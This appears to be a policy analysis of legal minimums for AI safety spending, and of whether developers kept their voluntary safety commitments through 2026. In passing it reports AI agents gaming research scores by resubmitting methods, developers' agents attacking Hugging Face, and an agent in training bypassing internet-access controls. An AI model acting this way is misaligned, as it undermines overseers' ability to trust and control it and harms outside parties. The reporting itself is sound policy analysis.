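A and B measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results improve as it adds compute. The most important number, θ (theta), measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. If θ is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

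The safety figure is the odds that the company doesn't cause a disaster, so a figure of 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 5% chance of disaster. Each company's chance of winning the race equals its share of the total performance. The winner collects a prize only if no company causes a disaster. If any company does, they all take a loss. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company could do better by changing only its own.

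Among identical companies, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is larger than α ÷ β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a price rise leads each company to halve its safety and performance compute. If θ is 2, each company's odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 41%, because a weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds get 16% worse.

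Subsidies have less predictable effects. Cheap compute for one company can lower overall safety, even if that company is somewhat more careful than its rivals, partly because the rivals may cut corners to keep up. In the model, a huge subsidy does raise safety, because the favoured company gets far enough ahead to concentrate on it. But that result holds only if the prize for winning doesn't grow with performance, and few governments would want to pick a winner that way.

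The model has no spending minimum, but its formulas give a rough estimate of what one would do. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute uses 10 for safety and 90 for performance, and has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. With θ at 2, requiring it to spend at least 30% of its compute on safety would cut that chance to 2.3%, because safety would get more compute and the company would have less performance to make safe. If the company bought more compute to keep 90 units for performance, the chance would still be only 2.6%. The chance would return to 5% only if the company had almost five times its original compute.

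This is encouraging for supporters of a minimum, but it depends on θ. If θ is −1, the company is safest when it divides its compute evenly, and it is no safer devoting 83% to safety than 17%. AI Futures Project's plan would eventually reserve roughly 83% for safety, though it also aims to slow capabilities.

The formulas also assume that more safety compute makes AI safer, which is the point in dispute. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that scores on safety tests improve steadily with compute, but they concede that researchers have studied this far less than compute's effect on performance. Companies in the model can't relabel performance work as safety work, or enter or leave the race. The findings come from solving the model for many numerical cases, so they are observed patterns rather than proofs.

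Jensen and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Han and colleagues, who modelled taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development. Both could reduce risk, but only taxes could hold back useful innovation. A minimum would probably carry the same danger, because it would also impose costs on companies whose systems were already safe.

### India's 2% rule

With its Companies Act of 2013, India became the first country to require some companies to spend a share of their profits on social purposes or explain why they hadn't. The law covers any company with yearly net profits above 50 million rupees, then about $770,000, or with sales or net worth above much higher limits. The target is 2% of average profits over the previous three years. Companies choose from a long list of causes that includes education, health and the arts. A company that misses the target without an acceptable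 explanation faces a fine that starts at about $150 and rises by about $15 a day.

*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) compares companies covered by the law with companies that weren't. Once the law took effect, the chance that a covered company reported any social spending rose by about 33 percentage points. Spending rose by about 6 million rupees per covered company, or 9% of the previous year's average among companies with such spending. These are large effects for such a weak penalty. However, most companies hadn't previously had to disclose this spending, and Dharmapala and Khanna counted missing figures as zero, so some of the increase may be spending that companies were already doing but not reporting. They also found an increase when they left out the missing figures.

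The data are better for the 100 largest companies, which already had to disclose their social spending. After the law took effect, those that had spent less than 2% spent more, while those that had spent more than 2% cut back towards it. Total spending still rose. Dharmapala and Khanna tested whether the companies that cut back were just returning to normal after unusually generous years, but this didn't seem to explain the cuts. 2% may have become the accepted amount, or generosity may have done less for a company's reputation once every company was expected to spend.

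A required minimum could lead AI developers that already spend more than it to cut back. Suppose three developers each have a research budget of $10 billion and spend 4%, 8% and 20% of it on safety, for a total of $3.2 billion. A 10% minimum raises the first two to $1 billion each. If the third drops to 10% as well, the total falls to $3 billion. If it drops only to 15%, the total rises to $3.5 billion. Legislators could forbid companies to spend less than their own recent average, but companies would then hesitate to raise their spending, because doing so would raise their future minimum.

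Some Indian companies also seem to have replaced advertising with social spending. The share of covered companies that advertised fell, perhaps because a well-publicised social project can partly serve as advertising. The evidence for this is weaker among the smaller companies. India's rules don't count anything a company would have done in the normal course of business towards the minimum. A minimum for AI safety could hardly exclude such work, because testing and monitoring models is part of a developer's business. Developers could therefore more easily relabel existing spending as safety spending.

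When news broke in August 2010 that the government planned to make 2% spending compulsory, companies just above the profit threshold lost about 3% of their market value compared with companies just below it. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, put the average loss at 4.1%. Investors apparently expected companies to get little back from the spending.

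Dharmapala and Khanna's study is fair evidence that even a weakly enforced minimum can raise spending, but they did not measure whether the money did any good. Supporters of an AI minimum need to show both. AI developers may also have a stronger reason to evade the rule than Indian companies do. An Indian carmaker can pay for a school without taking engineers off its next car, but a developer that does more safety research may have to take researchers and chips away from its next model.

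### American health insurers

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required US health insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums from individual and small-group plans on medical claims, and at least 85% of premiums from large-group plans. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference. If it collects $100 from individual customers and pays $79 in claims, it owes them $1. Insurers refunded over $1 billion for the first year.

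The rule was meant to lower premiums. *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had usually been below the minimum with insurers that had already met it. In the individual market, the insurers below the minimum raised the share of premiums they paid out by about 7 percentage points, roughly their earlier shortfall. They did this mostly by paying about 7% more in claims, while premiums hardly changed. In the group market, claims rose by about 2%, though that estimate is imprecise.

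An insurer below the minimum has little reason to keep costs down. If it bargains with a hospital for lower prices, it pays for the negotiators and then has to refund the savings to its customers. A safety minimum could have a similar effect on a developer. If the law requires $1 billion of safety research and the company's researchers find a way to do the year's work for $600 million, the company still has to spend the other $400 million. It gains from their efficiency only if it has more good safety projects to fund.

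Insurers could also have met the rule by reporting administrative costs as medical ones. Cicala and colleagues found signs that administrative spending fell, but by far too little for relabelling to explain the rise in claims. This is encouraging for minimums in general but less so for AI, because a developer does most of its safety research itself and decides what to call it, while a medical claim starts with a bill from a doctor or hospital outside the insurer.

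Patients may have benefited from the higher claims. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably reduced patients' out-of-pocket costs. But insurers may also have just paid hospitals more for the same care. The study can't separate the two effects, and legislators would face the same uncertainty if developers' safety spending rose by 7%.

Insurers that were already above the minimum changed little, unlike India's most generous companies. The Indian result is probably the better guide to AI, because a developer can cancel a safety project whenever it likes, while an insurer can't easily cut its claims when its customers are ill.

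An AI regulator should also check last year's compute records instead of next year's plan, just as the federal insurance rule depends on what insurers have actually spent. Before 2011, 29 states had minimums of their own, but officials often checked only insurers' forecasts when they approved premiums. In states that required at least 75% in the individual market, more than 40% of coverage in 2010 was in plans that fell short.

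A version of the refund might deal with waste by letting a developer that ran out of good projects pay the unspent part of its minimum into a common fund. The company in the earlier example would then do $600 million of research and pay $400 million into the fund. The law would need to limit how much a company could pay in, or some might pay the whole amount and stop doing safety research themselves.

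### What safety research is short of

A minimum would do little good if safety research lacked something that more money and computing power couldn't provide. Jan Leike's complaint about his team at OpenAI suggests that compute was scarce there. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes researchers' time as the bottleneck in fixing known faults, because someone has to think of each fix, train a model with it and check that it works. The study, partly from Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could do this work instead.

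The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known faults in small, freely available models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on a single chip, checked the model's scores on several safety tests and tried again. Agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. For each fault, they also held back one safety test that the agents never saw.

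On all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden test. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method did better than the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' best method was also chosen from roughly 150 attempts, and the top score from that many noisy tests is usually raised a bit by luck.

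An agent still cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. If companies can buy this kind of research by the hour, they can expand safety work much faster than when they had to wait for universities to train more people. Requiring them to spend a minimum share of their money on safety would then be more promising than it was a few years ago.

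The results give less support to a minimum share of compute. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and training each for half an hour would take about 800 hours on one chip. That is half a minute of computing for a developer with 100,000 such chips. No company could fill even 5% of its compute with work this small. But Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to need far more compute, since some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would have to repeat those runs many times.

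In another test, closer to what a developer would do, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, the agent brought the model's score on a safety audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full safety training scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten faults, so the two versions may differ in ways it missed.

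All of this concerns faults that somebody already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the fixes would survive heavy further training. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when research has no reliable test, AI agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then be wrongly confident that its next system was safe.

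A larger safety budget could do harm if a company can't tell good safety research from bad. The company might hold a model back if its safety case were weak, but release the same model after spending $1 billion on research that only looked sound. It would need people who can judge the research, and hiring them is much harder than buying chips.

A minimum could still help if some of the money went to better ways of checking. Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked towards a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so new and varied tests would make the rest of the research more useful. But without a rule that reserves money for these tests, companies would probably fill their quotas with work on known faults, which is cheap and easy to show to an auditor.

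### How large the minimum should be

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the best-known attempt to calculate how much a whole country should spend. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person.

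Jones's main case assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, with the danger arriving once, in ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the model implies that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for ten years. The table shows how this figure changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

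| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of all runs, because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly reduced it.

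These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. Ten years at 15.8% adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which would leave this much risk:

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^1.58 ≈ 0.67%

The risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is worth $10 million. But 1.58 years of GDP is about $134,000 per person. The figures seem to differ because the model includes ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. On the main assumptions, even the first dollar of spending would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

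The case for spending a lot still holds, because it depends heavily on how large the risk is. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety, and more if future generations are counted. But this estimate still relies on an assumption about how much risk each dollar removes.

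According to Gilson (2026), Jones's more modest conclusion from his model is that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. A minimum for developers couldn't come close to this. If three companies each had a research budget of $10 billion, a 10% rule would produce $3 billion, about a hundredth of the $310 billion. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. The tax would also make compute more expensive, which could help or hurt depending on θ in the model of Jensen and colleagues.

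Legislators therefore can't use his estimate to decide whether a company should spend 5%, 10% or a third of its research budget on safety. The other evidence gives reasons to start with a low figure, because companies can fill a small quota with good projects and gain less by cheating on it. But a low minimum also leaves careful companies more room to cut back, as the most generous companies did in India.

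### What a trial could show

AI Futures Project's pilot would show officials whether they could enforce a minimum. To learn whether the minimum made models safer, they would need something to compare the results with.

There are too few frontier developers to test the minimum reliably by applying it to half of them, chosen at random. With six developers, there are 20 ways to choose three. Even if the minimum had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three developers under it all ended up with safer models than the other three. With four developers, the chance would be 1 in 6.

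There are far more research projects than frontier developers. A fund like the UK AI Security Institute's, which attracts far more applicants than it can support, could run a lottery among the good proposals. It might choose 200 and give 50 of them extra money, 50 extra compute, 50 both and 50 neither. After a year, outside experts who didn't know which project had received what would run hidden tests on the fixes for known faults. They would check work that can't be tested by searching it for mistakes. Legislators would have a good reason to base the minimum on compute if extra compute helped a lot and extra money didn't, and a good reason not to set a minimum if neither helped.

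To learn how companies respond to a legal duty, which a lottery among projects wouldn't show, the government could make every developer publish its safety spending for a year and then bring in a 5% minimum, with companies starting six months apart in random order. Officials could see whether the most careful companies cut their safety spending, and whether models did better on hidden safety tests than their general capability would predict. With so few companies, the results would be suggestive at best, and good scores on tests for known dangers wouldn't rule out unknown ones. But if models got no safer when the minimum rose from 5% to 10%, it would be hard to justify raising it to 25%.

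## Have voluntary commitments to the US government held?

A legal minimum would be unnecessary if companies did the same safety work because they had promised to. The leading American developers have been making promises to the federal government since 2023, long enough to check whether they have kept some of those promises.

Accidents, worried employees and officials who want reassurance push companies to make these promises, but rivals, investors and sometimes officials make them hard to keep. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Clark had written that developers don't fully understand the systems they are growing. Criticism like this gives companies a reason to say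 less about risks in future.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 President Biden's White House announced promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises. They would have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), and would share what they learned about risks with the government and one another. They would guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them has the model. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. They would also research risks to society and use AI to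 address problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. Read literally, it did not apply to a new model that was only the second best in the world. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the promises. The White House had never set up a way to monitor them, so outside researchers did.

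### What the companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. They looked for evidence in documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

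On average, companies passed 53% of the questions. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows the average for each promise and the scores of four frontier developers.

| Promise | Average of all 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
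|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Publish abilities, limits and test results | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Red-team models | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
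| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues give two different averages for protecting model weights because they score Palantir at 0% in their text and 100% in a table. The top average for any promise, 92%, is inflated because companies that generated no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that did generate them averaged 84%, which is still the best result.

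These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons, scored zero. The scoring could also be generous. Meta passed the question on protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse. The two researchers agreed on 76% of their first scores, which isn't very high, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague promises. For example, a promise to "advance privacy" doesn't specify exactly what a company must do.

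The study also can't show that the promises changed the companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group did better because the promises fitted its existing business more closely.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

About two weeks before the White House's announcement, OpenAI made a more specific public promise. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. This is the closest any developer's promise has come to setting a minimum share of resources for safety.

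The sentence can mean at least two things. OpenAI might have meant a fifth of the compute it had in July 2023 in each of the four years, or a fifth of one year's compute spread over four years, which is 5% a year. Either way, the amount is fixed, so its share of the company's compute falls as the company grows. The table shows how quickly the share falls for an imaginary developer that starts with 100 units of compute a year and triples its supply every year.

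| Year | Total compute | Share for safety, at 20 units a year | Share for safety, at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

OpenAI could therefore have kept its word to the letter and still spent under 1% of its compute on the problem by the end.

OpenAI apparently didn't keep its promise even in the first year. The people who backed Leike's complaint told Fortune that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI published no figures that could settle the question. The team did produce some work, including a study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months into the four-year promise. Within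 days, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Sam Altman later described the 20%, which had been meant for this team, as covering safety work across the whole company.

Closing its best-known safety team that year did not lower OpenAI's score on the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues gave it the point for advancing safety research because it had published some, and their method couldn't account for the closure. They did not give it the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection received.

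In the same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Nine of them had also signed the White House promises, and the others included xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them, a stricter promise than any in the White House list. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and didn't finish it until August.

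### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. A new version without that pledge took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer slow development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

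Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead" wouldn't help anyone. The company argued that if only careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company couldn't achieve some of the strongest protections without government help.

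This is a real example of the Ash and Birch problem. Anthropic, the developer that had talked most about pausing, decided it could not promise to pause alone. Supporters of a binding rule can fairly count this as evidence, because Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing was that nothing bound its rivals. A sceptic might answer that any company can find a competitor to blame, and that nobody outside Anthropic decides whether its lead is "significant". OpenAI's safety framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

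Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. METR (2026) reviewed part of the first report and found in May that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected that the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The new promise is weaker than a pledge to stop, but it at least let outsiders find a bad argument in the report.

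The new policy came out in the same week as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him until February 27 to let the military use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. On February 26 Amodei publicly refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

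The shared date doesn't show that either event led to the other. The policy was about when Anthropic would stop building models, while the dispute was about what a customer could do with finished ones. Anthropic gave up a promise about when it would stop but kept its limits on customer use, even though it lost a very large customer by keeping them.

In June the administration made it harder for developers that supply the military to keep some of their promises. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), departments must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. A developer that had promised to withdraw any model it caught deceiving users might therefore need permission first if the military were using that model.

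### Testing before release

Of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared private information about risks with the government. Both had signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. The arrangement continued after the change of president, and in September 2025 both companies described weaknesses that the renamed institute had helped them find and fix.

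In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The government suspended Anthropic's models that same month, so a company might well hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

Both kinds of pressure came from the White House. In its fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House also took credit for eliminating Biden's AI policies and for Trump's December 2025 order against differing state laws.

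On August 4 officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how the review would work, but they kept the resulting rules private and smaller developers complained, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). In September a group of organisations asked for the rules to be made public in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), partly so that Congress could see them while writing its own. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what a company agreed to do or whether it has done it.

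### Pauses after the break-ins

AI developers took their most expensive voluntary measures so far in the summer of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

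OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got past controls on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the pause covered other training, testing and use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. Later that month the company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

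These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes slow down without a law, even though each one left expensive chips idle or moved them to less valuable work. But most of the pauses followed an embarrassing accident, and a company that pauses after its agents have attacked someone is mainly trying to avoid a second attack. Each company also decided alone when to start again.

OpenAI may have kept an earlier promise. Its framework required it to stop developing any model with critical abilities until it had worked out suitable safeguards. In August the company said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the critical level in hacking, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began to release the model with limits on its hacking abilities. OpenAI may have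 got all of this right, but the episode is weak evidence for self-regulation because the company wrote the rule, judged the model and decided that its own safeguards were good enough.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 promises. Amazon and Microsoft, which had also signed in 2023, did not sign the accord.

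The text fills one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of it. Each company promises four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
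- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards, and accepted that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The accord creates no penalty and no regulator. Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. The auditor reports to the company's board, and nothing in the quoted text requires anyone to publish the findings. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has used that power against some that broke their privacy promises. It could in theory do the same here, but it would struggle to prove that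 a company's controls weren't "robust".

Part of the accord repeats what the companies had already promised. In 2023 they agreed to let outside experts test their models, and all five signatories that were scored could show some outside testing by the end of 2024. An audit of a company's controls would be new for most of them, because it checks whether the company would notice a dangerous model rather than testing the model itself.

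The government has since added deadlines. Members of its AI task force met the six companies on December 3, and the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are also to announce by December 31 how they will monitor their models for unexpected access to other systems. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

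These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 promises, which had no deadlines. By January it should be clear whether Meta, for example, has hired an auditor, though it may not be clear how good the auditor is, how much it can see, or what it finds. The accord also doesn't specify any amount of money, staff or compute, so a company could satisfy it with a small audit contract and one board meeting.

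### Outsiders with access

In his September essay, two weeks before the accord, Amodei asked for closer scrutiny and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators who would, among other things, check that the company follows its stated safety practices and report incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed to do the same at OpenAI. By the end of November, Amodei had reported that evaluators were at work at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed its agreements with four outside firms.

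Both companies therefore acted on this promise within about ten weeks, much faster than anyone acted on most of the 2023 list. They haven't fully kept it, though. thezvi credits them with letting evaluators in but says they haven't given them the employee-like access they offered, because they have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying.

A separate investigation shows how useful access to a developer's data and staff can be. METR, an independent monitoring group, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to news reports in early November. METR had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed its staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it free use of their models.

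After comparing what Anthropic had published with private information, METR concluded that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. Nobody could have learned this from the documents Wang and colleagues used to score companies.

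METR's plausible range for the speed-up was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer can mark. Anthropic also removed a lot from the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, and a safety regulator would face the same choice. But a regulator could read the full version and act on it. The public has to trust METR, which needs Anthropic's permission to return.

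### Six weeks in November

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its behaviour. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the decision and called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic now requires its most sensitive work to run on computers with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

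Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but it can still use it for safety and security research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that this period is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

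The best argument against reading much into this comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Only Anthropic knew the original date and will know when training starts. The company had already disclosed in its October stock market filing that it had delayed a training run by more than a month, so the November announcement was partly old news. It also kept releasing products on schedule. Under the 14-day rule, the company decides which research counts as safety, a problem that a minimum safety share would have on a larger scale.

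The filing is also the best evidence of the delay, because misleading investors carries legal risk, and the blog acknowledges that something changed. Breaking the 2023 promises carried no comparable penalty.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, but it is hard to argue that they punished the company for slowing down.

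Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises were a poor guide to what the companies later did. In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and nine months later it delayed a training run that no promise required it to delay. One of its reasons was to protect its weights, as it had promised the White House in July 2023. OpenAI failed to deliver a fixed share of compute that it had promised in writing.

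### Which promises lasted

Companies kept the promises that were easy to keep or helped them sell products. All 16 companies in the White House study published their models' abilities, which is close to advertising. The promise to share information had four parts, and fewer companies kept the harder ones. Every company had joined a suitable forum, but only 56% could show that they shared private information with other companies, 44% belonged to a forum that exchanged information about risks, and 13% shared private information with the government.

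A clear technical standard also seems to help companies keep their commitments. Six of the eight companies that make sound or images sit on the steering committee of an industry coalition that sets rules for labelling AI-generated content. Their engineers know what a correct label looks like, and outsiders can test one. No such standard exists for empowering a safety team, and only two companies passed the question on that commitment.

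Commitments also seem more likely to hold when someone outside the company is expecting something specific. Federal testers would have noticed if OpenAI had stopped giving them models, and METR could compare a risk report with the data behind it. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the supply of chips to Leike's team, and the public learned about the shortage only after he resigned.

Companies have found it hardest to keep long or open-ended promises to give up something their rivals also want. OpenAI's 20% pledge was to last four years, and Anthropic's pledge to pause had no end date. The measures that companies carried out in 2026 mostly lasted between two and six weeks. A minimum safety share would be open-ended and costly, so a voluntary version would be among the promises least likely to last.

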